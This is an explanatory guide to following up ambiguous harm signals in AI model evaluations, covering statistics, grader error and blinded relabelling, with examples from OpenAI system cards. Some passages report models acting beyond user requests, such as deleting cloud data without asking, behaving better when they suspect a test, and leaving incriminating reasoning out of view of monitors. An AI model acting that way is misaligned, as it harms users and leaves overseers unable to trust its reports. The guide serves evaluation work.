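# Following up ambiguous harm signals from AI system evaluations

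## What an ambiguous harm signal is

Developers usually test a new AI model for harmful behaviour before releasing it, and compare its results with those of the model it replaces. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, using eight categories of disallowed content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that the flagship version, Sol, performed about as well as its predecessor GPT-5.5 in seven categories. In the eighth, gore (gratuitously graphic content), the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.800 to 0.708.

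A result like this is a harm signal, meaning an unconfirmed and unexplained result that suggests a system may cause more of some harm than its comparator. The comparator is what evaluators measure the system against, such as an earlier model (as here), ordinary medical care or human drivers. The excess is the number of harmful events above what they would expect from the comparator or the usual rate. OpenAI's table gives proportions without the number of prompts, but all seven gore scores are multiples of 1/65, so the test probably used 65 prompts. If so, GPT-5.5 failed on 13 and Sol on 19, an excess of six bad answers.

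An event rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of opportunities for them. Those opportunities may be prompts, conversation turns, patients or miles driven, and the rate means little unless the reader knows which. Sol's 29% failure rate on gore does not describe ordinary conversations, where such a rate would be alarming, for reasons explained below.

Six events could easily be due to chance. A worse score for gore is stronger evidence if the evaluator predicted it than if they found it by looking through eight categories, any of which could have produced a bad score by chance. Even a difference too large to be random can have several explanations. The model may have become more willing to write such material. The grader, the person or model that labels each output as harmful or not, may have made mistakes. For example, OpenAI traced a poor score for hate in its *GPT-5.5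 System Card* (2026) to translation requests that broke no policy. Or the test may have provoked behaviour that is rare in ordinary use.

A harm signal can remain ambiguous even when it is unlikely to be due to chance, as a case from August 2026 shows. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's update on new versions of the models for ChatGPT, describes a test of Sol in long conversations with simulated users who pressed it on self-harm. Sol's messages complied with policy 90.1% of the time, against 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the failure rate roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the fall in compliance statistically significant, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity. The result also depends on which model Sol is compared with, because the May version of GPT-5.5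 Instant complied only 85.2% of the time, less often than Sol.

### Where signals arise

Most signals about AI models come from tests that give a model a set of prompts and count the outputs that a grader labels harmful. The prompts may be representative, or they may be challenging, meaning that evaluators chose them because they tend to produce failures. OpenAI built the test behind the gore result around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Evaluators can use such a test to compare two models, but not to estimate how often either one does harm.

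An evaluator needs prompts that are representative of ordinary use for that. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let the company use their data, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic grader then labelled the replies. OpenAI used these labels to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would violate its harassment policy. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, an increase of about 20 per 100,000. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate remained low. It described the change as a 40% increase, which is also correct but gives a rather different impression.

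A bad test result may overstate a problem, because AI models can behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an AI agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models they examined succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the test's objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A poor score may therefore partly reflect a model's wrong guess about the test's objective. Hsu and Arnesen did not study single-answer tests of gore or hate, so their finding may not apply there, but a similar effect is possible whenever a signal comes from an artificial setting.

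Trials in which people use an AI system measure what happens to people. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, which are the system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which follow when somebody acts on those outputs. It argues that fixed tests cannot capture how people interpret an output and what they then do. A clinician may spot dangerous advice and ignore it, or may ignore sound advice, so there can be more bad outputs than injured patients, or fewer. A trial can measure injuries directly by comparing patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians do not, as researchers did in a group of Kenyan clinics. But serious outcomes are rare in most such trials, and an excess in one group may be only a handful of deaths.

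Monitoring after release counts events in actual use, such as flagged conversations, user complaints or crashes per million miles. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during both training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to draw out bad behaviour. Monitoring covers so much use that harms too rare for any test will eventually turn up. But the comparison is usually weaker than in a trial, because people choose whether to use the system, their habits change from month to month, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

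### What luck can do to a count

Even if Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to fail on prompts about gore, two runs of 65 prompts would seldom give identical failure counts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference between the models. For 13 failures against 19, it is about 0.3 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about three out of ten comparisons. This does not mean there is a 30% probability that the two models are equally safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible a difference was to begin with.

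Sol's score is therefore weak evidence. OpenAI's remark that gore was the exception covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, and the score of Luna, the cheapest version, is stronger evidence for it. Luna failed on 27 of the presumed 65 prompts, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 against GPT-5.5. But Luna is also less capable than Sol, and may fail more often for that reason.

A confidence interval is often more useful than a p-value, because it shows how large the difference might be. It is a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Evaluators usually compute it at the 95% level, which means that the method yields a range containing the truth in about 95 uses out of 100. For Sol and GPT-5.5 the interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer failures to about 24 points more. The result is compatible with no change at all, and it is also compatible with a failure rate that has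 more than doubled. (These calculations treat the two runs as separate samples. Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt could be sharper.)

Evaluators commonly call a difference statistically significant if the p-value falls below a cutoff such as 0.05. With that cutoff, about one in 20 comparisons between equally safe systems will produce a false alarm, an apparent increase or decrease where nothing has changed. OpenAI used 0.1 for its representative prompts, which accepts false alarms in up to one in ten such comparisons. This seems reasonable when the aim is to notice harms.

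The opposite failure is a missed harm, where the system really is worse but the test does not flag it. How often this happens depends on power, the chance that a test of a given size detects a real effect of a given size. If the true failure rate on gore rose from 20% to 30%, a test with 65 prompts per model and a cutoff of 0.05 would detect the rise about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take a little over 300 prompts per model.

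When a test has low statistical power, "not statistically significant" is weak reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a worse score for hate on tests with images and adds that the regression is not significant. How reassuring that is depends on how large a regression the test could have detected. OpenAI made a related point about its alignment tests when it revised the card a few days later, writing that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

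### Harms too rare for the test

Statistical power becomes a much more serious problem as harms get rarer. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, or about 10,000 times in a billion. A test of 1,000 prompts would produce 0.01 cases on average, so about 99 in 100 such tests would find none. If a new model doubled the rate, there would be about 10,000 more cases per billion uses, but about 98 in 100 such tests would still find none. An evaluator would need about 300,000 representative prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one case at the original rate. Distinguishing the doubled rate from the original with the conventional 80% power would take roughly 2.4 million prompts for each model.

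Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the same point with a smaller rate. A model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million will produce one such answer a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any particular day. To measure how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss, they put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' refusals, to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its default answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two of the models changed places in the safety ranking after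 1,000 answers per request.

The larger percentages may be unreliable because counts of rare events are very sensitive to small error rates in the grading. A grader that wrongly flags harmless answers at a rate of one in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000, even if the model never misbehaved.

Answering everything 10,000 times also takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer samples, called importance sampling. They alter the internal activations of a copy of the model so that harmful answers become common, and collect answers from that copy. To correct for having made harm more likely, they weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate is for a given request,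 so a developer who wants the rate in ordinary use also has to know how often people make requests like it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who sees an ambiguous signal can mistake noise for harm or dismiss a real harm. For a test of fixed size, a stricter cutoff gives fewer false alarms but more missed harms. Larger samples and better grading can reduce both errors, but they cost money and take time.

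The two errors also affect different people. Chasing noise takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. It also affects users, who wait longer for a better model and may get one that refuses legitimate requests because the developer trained it against a harm that never increased. In the August case, Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well and how safely models serve clinicians, against 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Holding Sol back over the self-harm result would have kept that improvement from users too.

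When an evaluator dismisses a real harm, it falls on the person in the conversation, the patient or the other road user, who will probably never learn that a test had hinted at it. These people have no say in where the cutoff lies. Very often the developer sets it, and a false alarm affects the developer immediately, while a missed harm may appear months later as scattered incidents or not at all. Developers therefore have some reason to lean towards dismissal even when they act in good faith, and everyone else has a reason to want the cutoff fixed before the results come in.

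### The order of the work

A sensible follow-up starts with the easiest check, rechecking the events themselves, because a p-value computed from mislabelled answers is meaningless. If the check confirms the count, the evaluator asks how often chance would produce such an excess, and then how the answer changes after allowing for all the other harms and groups that the test examined. The evaluator also chooses whether to count only the one harm or all harms of the same severity, which matters because the two counts can support different conclusions. The evaluator can then decide whether the signal deserves more work and, if it does, repeat the test on data that played no part in raising the signal. If the excess appears again, the evaluator looks for its cause. The evaluator then closes the follow-up and reports the outcome, even if the excess has disappeared.

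## Checking that the extra harms were counted correctly

An evaluator who sees an excess should read the cases behind it before calculating anything. If Sol gave 19 unacceptable answers about gore and GPT-5.5 gave 13, one person can read all 32 in a morning. Some mistakes are obvious on reading, such as a conversation logged twice or a reply attributed to the wrong model. In a clinical trial, two clinics may report the same death. A few such mistakes could account for an excess of six events.

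The reader then compares each case with the written definition of the harm, because a reply can be unpleasant without breaking the policy being tested. If the definition is vague, the evaluator should clarify the wording and recheck every case in both arms (the two sides of the comparison) against it. Otherwise the new wording will tend to suit the arm whose cases prompted it.

### How the definition changes the count

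The choice of definition can decide which system looks safer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model could make an error of commission, by recommending a harmful action, or an error of omission, by leaving out something the patient needed. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors. (The abstract gives this as a share of all errors, but the results put omissions at 50.2% of harmful errors of every severity.)

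An evaluator who counted only harmful recommendations would therefore miss about three-quarters of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues included a dummy model that offered every patient only reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, while the best real models averaged between 11.8 and 14.6. If only harmful recommendations had counted, the dummy would have made almost no errors and looked like the safest system in the study.

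Counting cases instead of errors changes the ranking again. The worst real models made about 40 severe errors, more than the dummy, but no real model made a severe error in more than 22.2% of cases, compared with about 29% for the dummy.

The 76.6% figure partly reflects the study's design. The figure was 63.9% for a program that chose actions at random, so the mix of actions on offer explains much of why omissions predominate. Still, the problem extends well beyond medicine. Tests for disallowed content usually count only what a model writes, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

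### Denominators and changes to the test

Even with an agreed definition, a rate can mislead if the two arms had different opportunities for harm. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The figures differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to contain a mistake.

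A score can even get worse because a model behaves better. OpenAI measured how well a monitor could use a model's reasoning alone to detect when the model was promising to keep working in the background but had no way to do so. The monitor did worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. But Sol made such promises much less often, so each measurement had only two to five cases, and those cases were unusually hard to detect.

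The comparison also fails if something other than the model changed between the two runs, such as the grader's instructions, the prompts, the software that runs the test, or the filters that decide which data enter it. The surest check is to rerun the old model through exactly the same process as the new one. Published results can have similar problems. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original runs.

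### When most of the flags are wrong

An automatic grader's flags are less reliable when the harm is rare, because false flags can outnumber correct ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels 100,000 conversation turns, 10 of which are harmful. It flags nine of the harmful turns, but it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

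Suppose the new model behaves no worse, but its style causes slightly more false flags, perhaps because it quotes more of the user's message before refusing. If specificity falls to 99.88%, the grader produces about 129 flags.

| Model | True harms | Harms flagged | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, specificity 99.9% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| New model, same behaviour, specificity 99.88% | 10 | 9 | 120 | 129 |
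| New model, twice as harmful, specificity 99.9% | 20 | 18 | 100 | 118 |

A slip of two hundredths of a percentage point adds more flags than a doubling of the real harm. A larger sample makes this worse. With 100,000 turns, chance alone could easily produce a gap between 109 and 129 flags (the p-value is about 0.2). With a million turns, the counts would be about 1,090 and 1,290 and the p-value would fall far below 0.001, so the evaluator would become very confident of a difference in behaviour that does not exist.

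Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) cautions that apparent accuracy can hide limited practical value when events are rare. The grader in the example labels 99.9% of turns correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would label 99.99% correctly. The paper also warns about test sets with an unrealistic balance of cases. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless turns, the example grader would flag about 900 harmful turns and one harmless turn, and would seem nearly perfect.

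Reading the flagged turns reveals false alarms but not the harms that the grader missed. In the example, one missed harm lies among almost 99,900 unflagged turns, and a random sample of them is very unlikely to include it. A better method is to test the grader on cases already known to be harmful, including difficult ones, and count how many it catches. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with the monitor that rates its coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated at severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline transcripts it did so only 69% of the time.

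OpenAI also tested whether the monitor would detect kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe. Staff removed each category from the instructions in turn and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so a model that misbehaved in a new way might appear to have fewer serious failures than its predecessor. OpenAI was developing further checks to pick up unusual cases with lower ratings.

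### Relabelling without knowing the source

Human readers can also be biased, because they usually know which model produced each case. Blinded relabelling avoids this by having people label cases from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. The evaluator collects the flagged cases, adds some unflagged ones so that reviewers do not assume everything is harmful, removes anything that identifies the source, and shuffles them. At least two people independently label each case against the written definition, and another person settles any disagreements. The evaluator looks up the sources and recounts only after the labels are final.

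In the worked example, the reviewers would read all 238 flags and confirm about nine for each model, and the excess of 20 would disappear. If the new model had become twice as harmful, they would confirm about 18 for the new model and nine for the old one. This method can tolerate some reviewer mistakes. If reviewers wrongly upheld one in 20 of the false flags, the counts for two equally safe models would be about 14 and 15.

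Blinding matters most for borderline cases, which may be more common than clear ones. In the collection that OpenAI used to test its monitor, borderline cases outnumbered clear ones by three to one. With that mix, a reviewer could defend any total from 21 severe cases to 84, depending on how they classified the borderline ones. The proportions may differ in ordinary use. A developer's employee who knows which cases come from the new model could give it the benefit of the doubt without being dishonest.

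It is hard to blind reviewers completely to the source of a model's text, because regular users learn to recognise its style. One check is to ask reviewers to guess the source of each case. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. In a medical trial, a doctor judging the cause of death can be blinded by first removing any mention of the AI tool from the patient's record.

### What happened with GPT-5.5

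The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 includes several bad results that went through checks of this kind, with mixed outcomes. On challenging prompts about hate, the score fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, a drop OpenAI attributed to permitted translation requests.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If both models received the same translation requests, the grader should have marked GPT-5.4 down for them too. GPT-5.4 may have refused more of them, which would mean that GPT-5.5's behaviour did change, though in a way that OpenAI permits. OpenAI left 0.868 in the table with a footnote. Scores for both models without the translation requests would have been much more informative.

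In July OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged test. It had scored only 0.822 on harassment in April, so something besides the merger probably changed, whether the prompts, the grader or the version of the model. The three older models in the table have exactly the scores they had in April for hate alone. OpenAI probably copied those scores without running the merged test on the older models. If so, the comparison with GPT-5.5 means little.

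The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925, and OpenAI did not explain why. Its published extremism scores from April to August all fit a test of 53 prompts, on which 0.925 would mean four failures. The difference between four failures and none could be chance (p ≈ 0.12), but reading the four conversations would take only a few minutes. OpenAI reported 0.925 again in July, alongside 0.962 for Sol and 0.981 for the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. In August it reported scores between 0.906 and 0.943 for the models it compared in ChatGPT. It did not explain the original fall either time.

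GPT-5.5 also appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 on representative prompts. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software, which removes personal details from conversations before analysis, was causing false positives. For example, the software might delete a name from the user's message, so that a reply correctly using the name looks fabricated. OpenAI thought these false positives might affect the two models differently and said it would investigate further.

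The July card does not settle this question. Fabricated facts appeared to increase again with Sol, and OpenAI again pointed to the measurement, this time saying that its grader for this category has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong. It also said that the April estimates could not be validated fairly because its methods had changed, and it did not say whether de-identification was to blame. Either explanation could be correct, but two apparent increases in a row are a good reason to relabel a few hundred cases blind.

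The most thorough follow-up in April was on coding. OpenAI took tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each redo the final turn, and used its monitor to rate the results. GPT-5.5 seemed slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. The most serious behaviour found was severity 3, which occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models. OpenAI later described severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

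Staff then sorted the flagged cases by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the subcategories covered 86.4% of the flags. Some showed statistically significant increases, though how much that means depends on how many subcategories OpenAI compared. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, or started changing code when the user had only asked a question. Specific findings like these are much more useful than an overall finding of "slightly more misaligned", because engineers can work on a particular behavior.

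The equal rates at severity 3 offer limited reassurance, because a rate that rounds to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so one model's measured rate could be almost three times the other's. Later figures are also inconclusive. In September OpenAI reported a severity 3 rate of 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than ten times the April figure for GPT-5.5. Part of that increase may be real, since OpenAI had found in July that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had also expanded its list of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, and had warned in July that its severity levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

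Reading the cases sometimes confirms a bad result. In two tests based on health questions, a monitor was less able to identify from GPT-5.5's written reasoning what had influenced the answer. OpenAI read the cases the monitor got wrong and found that a flaw in the monitor partly explained the result in one test: it mistook answers GPT-5.5 had only considered for its final choice. Staff rewrote the monitor's instructions, but this helped only a little, and they concluded that both regressions were real.

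### Checking the good results too

The main danger in this checking is that evaluators will investigate only the bad results. They will probably find a grading error that makes the new model look worse than it is, but good scores get much less scrutiny, so errors that make the model look better stay in the results.

Suppose two models are equally safe in ten categories. Grading errors add 20 false flags to the new model's count in each of five categories, and 20 to the old model's count in each of the other five. With the numbers from the earlier example, each model has 1,190 flags. An evaluator who investigates only the five categories where the new model looks worse will remove 100 false flags from its total and none from the old model's. The new model then appears about 8% safer, with 1,090 flags against 1,190, although every correction was accurate.

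The comparator's score needs the same scrutiny, because an excess can shrink when that score gets worse. GPT-5.5's gore score was 0.846 in OpenAI's April card, where the test was called "violence", and 0.800 in the July card. OpenAI said it had changed only the name. On the presumed 65 prompts, GPT-5.5's failures rose from 10 to 13. Sol has six more failures than GPT-5.5 using the July score and nine more using the April score, which lowers the p-value from about 0.3 to about 0.09.

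The changes were larger in the simulated conversations about mental health. GPT-5.5's score for self-harm fell from 0.937 in April to 0.868 in July. Sol's 0.856 looks unremarkable beside the July score, but its failure rate is more than double GPT-5.5's in April. In the general mental health category, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.981 to 0.820, which made Sol's 0.991 look like a large improvement. Other scores for GPT-5.5 improved, including its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose a weak comparator on purpose. OpenAI notes that it uses recent versions of older models and that their scores may vary slightly. But GPT-5.5's failure rate in the general mental health category rose from 1.9% to 18%, which is more than a slight variation and deserved an explanation as much as a bad score for Sol would have.

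In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave GPT-6 Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's lower count, OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags.

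A less sensitive monitor could also produce fewer flags, and this is harder to rule out. The monitor detects misbehaviour largely from a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Blinded reviewers could test this by checking what each model did in a sample of unflagged tasks. Because serious harm is so rare, they would need to concentrate on tasks that offered an opportunity for it.

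Even a perfect score can be worth investigating. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores for extremism on the challenging prompts. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the measured rate in actual use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between the two models. The researchers also corrected an error that had made their forecasting method look better than it was. They had entered one model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns when it was 267.7.

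Evaluators can avoid one-sided scrutiny by choosing the checks before they see the results. When a test has 50 or 60 prompts, they can read every failure by both models in every category, and a sample of the passes. When there is too much to read, they can sample cases at random from all categories, or investigate every change above a chosen size in either direction. If a check leads to a new rule, such as excluding translation requests, they should rescore every model under that rule, even those whose scores will get worse.

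## Judging an excess when the counts are small

Suppose a new model gives 10 harmful replies in 100,000 conversation turns, and the old model gives 2 in another 100,000. Blinded reviewers have confirmed all 12, so false flags do not explain the excess of eight. The evaluator needs to know how often chance alone would split 12 events so unevenly.

An exact test calculates this probability by counting outcomes. If the models are equally harmful and produced the same number of turns, each harmful turn is equally likely to have come from either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve harmful turns can be split between the models in 2^12, or 4,096, equally likely ways. Exactly 10 come from the new model in 66 of those ways, 11 in 12 ways, and all 12 in one way. The probability of 10 or more is therefore 79/4,096, or about 0.019.

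This p-value is one-sided because it includes only results that make the new model look worse. Chance could also have made the old model look worse, so evaluators usually double the figure, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.039. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but it is weaker evidence if the evaluator also looked at many other harms.

*Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) applies the same reasoning to vaccine trials and allows for unequal exposure. If the new model had produced 200,000 turns to the old model's 100,000, it would account for about two-thirds of the harmful turns even if the rate of harm had not changed. It would then produce 10 or more of the 12 harmful turns about 18% of the time.

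With so few events, a single case can change whether the difference is statistically significant. If reviewers reject one of the new model's ten harmful turns, the split is 9 to 2 and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.065. If they find one more harmful turn from the old model, the split is 10 to 3 and the p-value is 0.092. Even if the old model had no harmful turns, the new model would need six for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

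### How large the increase might be

The new model's rate is five times the old one's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 47. The evaluator finds this interval by applying the exact test to each possible value of the new model's expected share of the harmful turns, and keeping the values for which 10 out of 12 would not be a surprising result. These shares run from 0.516 to 0.979. A share s corresponds to a rate ratio of s/(1 − s), which gives the two limits.

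At the lower limit, the new model is only about 7% more harmful than the old one, and few people would delay a release over that. The alarming upper limit, a ratio of 47, mostly reflects how little is known about the old model's rate. Ten events in 100,000 turns are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100,000 for the new model, so a ratio of 47 is plausible only if the old model's true rate was below about 0.4 per 100,000. Evaluators should therefore report the two rates alongside the ratio.

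The exact interval is wider than it needs to be. In simulations with only ten events in total, Wei and colleagues found that exact 95% intervals contained the true value 98.6% of the time on average. They suggest a variant called mid-p when there are fewer than 60 events. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result, and for 10 against 2 it gives an interval of about 1.2 to 34. However, its coverage sometimes falls below 95%.

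Many simpler formulas can be unreliable here because they assume that an average follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that confidence intervals based on this assumption were too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

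When harms are rare, the number of events matters more than the number of turns, so even a hundred thousand turns don't avoid this problem. For the old model's two events, the standard formula gives a range of about −0.8 to 4.8 per 100,000, which includes impossible negative rates. For zero events, it gives a range of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never misbehaves.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a stated assumption about the plausible rates and update it with the data. If an evaluator starts by assuming that every rate is equally plausible for each model, counts of 10 against 2 give a probability of about 99% that the new model is more harmful. But this assumption leaves out the possibility that the rate is exactly the same for both models. An evaluator who has seen many releases with no change in the rate should be less than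 99% confident.

### What a clean result rules out

The rule of three is a quick way to interpret a test that finds no harm. If there are no harmful events in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is about 3/n. This limit is the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean result. If each trial has probability p of harm, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is small.

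So 100,000 clean turns would rule out rates above about 3 per 100,000. A service that handles a million turns a day could still produce up to 30 harmful ones daily. The clean run is also only weak evidence that a new model is safer than the old one in the example, which had 2 per 100,000, because a model with exactly that rate would produce a clean run about one time in seven.

A model can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a failure rate of several percent. GPT-5.4's perfect score for extremism, on a presumed 53 prompts, is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5.5% on prompts of that kind. GPT-5.5's apparent rise to 7.5% looks less dramatic when compared with 5.5% instead of zero.

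The rule also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed any harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a grader catches only 90% of harmful turns, the limit for 100,000 turns rises from 3 to about 3.3. If the grader misses a whole kind of harm, the limit doesn't cover that kind.

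The rule also doesn't help much with harms that would have happened anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A trial of an AI tool in clinics needs one too, because some patients will die with or without the tool.

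### Events that come in clusters

The coin-toss argument requires the 12 events to be independent, and harmful turns often are not. Once a user has talked a model into producing something it should refuse, the next few replies are likely to be harmful too. Similarly, several deaths among one clinician's patients in a medical trial may be due to the clinician's habits, or to the clinician treating sicker patients.

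Suppose every conversation in the example has 20 turns, the new model's ten harmful turns come from three conversations (five, three and two), and the old model's two come from separate conversations. The evaluator has then seen five conversations with harmful turns, rather than 12 independent events.

The usual measure of how much clustering inflates the variance is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how strongly observations in the same cluster resemble one another, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For a harm this rare, ρ is roughly the chance that, if one turn in a conversation is harmful, any given other turn in it is too. Here that chance averages 28/190, or about 0.147, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.147, or about 3.8. The new model's 100,000 turns therefore carry only about as much information as 26,000 independent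 ones.

Large clusters can matter even when outcomes within them are only slightly correlated. If each clinician in a trial treats 50 patients and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the trial provides about as much information as one with half as many independent patients.

Clustering can have large effects in ordinary AI tests too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in a score, with and without a correction for clusters. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The design effect is the square of this ratio, or about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on maths problems translated into several languages but only 1.10 on another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

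Asking the same question repeatedly also creates clusters. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who points out that "sample size" is ambiguous in a test with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers per question. The same difficulty arises with the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues put to each model 10,000 times. Three million answers show very precisely how a model handles those requests, but they are still evidence about only 313 requests.

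One remedy is to resample whole clusters, a form of the bootstrap. The evaluator draws conversations at random from each model's set, putting each one back before the next draw, until each new set is as large as the original. A conversation drawn twice contributes all its harmful turns twice. The evaluator calculates the excess from the new sets, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. In this example, the new model would do better than the old one in about 7% of the resamples, so the interval would include zero.

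Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the only bad conversations the bootstrap can resample are the three in the data. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals and standard corrections for clustering both did poorly on small tests. Of the methods they tried on small clustered tests, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width.

A simpler option is to repeat the exact test with one coin toss for each affected conversation. Five tosses give 32 possible outcomes. The new model gets at least ten of the 12 harmful turns in five of those outcomes, so the two-sided p-value is 0.31, compared with 0.039 when each turn is counted separately. If the ten turns had come from ten different conversations, the p-value would still be 0.039. An evaluator can check this in a few minutes by looking at the conversation identifiers.

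The rule of three needs the same care. If harmful turns tend to occur together, 100,000 clean turns are better treated as 5,000 clean conversations. This gives a much weaker bound, ruling out only harm in more than about one conversation in 1,700.

### What to compare the new system with

The evidence for an excess also depends on how precisely the baseline rate is known. The evaluator in the example reran the old model, but could have used a rate from past monitoring. Suppose the records give a rate of 2 per 100,000 and the evaluator treats it as the true rate. The chance of seeing ten or more events is then about 0.00005, compared with 0.019 from the exact test. But if the recorded rate is based on only two events, the true rate could easily be as high as 7 per 100,000, and the chance of ten or more events would then be about 0.17.

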